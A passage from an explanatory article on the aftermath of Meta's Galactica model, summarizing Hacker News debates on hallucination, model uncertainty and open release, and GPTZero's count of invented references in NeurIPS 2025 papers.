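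The formula assumes that errors are permanent. A model that notices a mistake, or looks up a source before finishing, can recover. The user somenameforme doubted that this happened much in practice, and described models that apologize for one wrong answer, offer another and then return to the first. The user bravura took LeCun's main point to be that text alone can't teach a model how the world works. Someone could read thousands of sentences about lions to learn their size, or look at two or three pictures. Others replied that writing already records what people see and feel.

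Two users argued about whether a model can tell when it doesn't know something. The user chongli wrote that people can say "I don't know", whereas a language model either has the answer or makes one up. Another user, og_kalu, said that models could recognize their own uncertainty much better than chance, but that the training done after the base model made their confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. If that is correct, the training that helped ChatGPT avoid Galactica's reception also made its errors harder to detect.

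These comments are about hallucination in general and don't mention Galactica, but they are relevant to LeCun's defence of it. If language models will always invent things, waiting for a reliable one means never releasing any, so it makes more sense to let people use them and check the results. But the same premise also supports his critics, because a company that believes the flaw is permanent has less excuse for advertising a model's ability to write finished articles.

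### How later threads remember the dispute

By the spring of 2024, some Hacker News users were praising Meta for its openness. One credited LeCun with pushing for it since before he joined the company. Others thought Meta was giving models away because this hurt competitors such as OpenAI and cost Meta little. One user wanted to pause work on more capable AI until researchers could show it was safe, while another wanted developers to release small models now and study how people abused them, before the models became more dangerous.

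In a 2026 discussion of open models, one commenter recalled "hysterical calls to limit access" at the time of the first Llama, and another described an attempt to reserve even basic techniques for "an exclusive guild". A third warned against laughing at people's doubts, citing the confidence of the Titanic's builders. Several commenters traced the spread of open models to Llama but disagreed about whether Meta had intended it or had only adapted after Llama leaked.

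None of these comments mentions Galactica. The ones about hysteria closely resemble mgraczyk's complaint about luddites in May 2022, and the calls for caution resemble the replies to it. Different people wrote the two sets of comments, so comparing them can't show whether anyone changed their mind. But they give no reason to think that Galactica shifted opinion on Hacker News about who should have access to models. The one clear reference to Galactica, from ChatGPT's first week, used it as a familiar example of invented citations.

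### Invented references since 2022

Black's forecast that invented references would get past reviewers has since come true, at least in part. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It found at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers, or about 1 percent of those checked. GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding them, but others can easily check whether a cited paper exists.

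Reviewers had accepted all of these papers, so the first step in Black's forecast had happened at one of the field's most selective conferences. The count doesn't show whether the next step happened, in which later authors copied the references. One percent of papers is also far from the flood that Marcus predicted, and a false reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong.

Withdrawing Galactica could not have prevented this, because researchers soon had general-purpose chatbots that did the same thing. In November 2022, The Decoder had warned that scientists might turn to ordinary language models even less accurate than Galactica, and that stopping work on one model was no solution.
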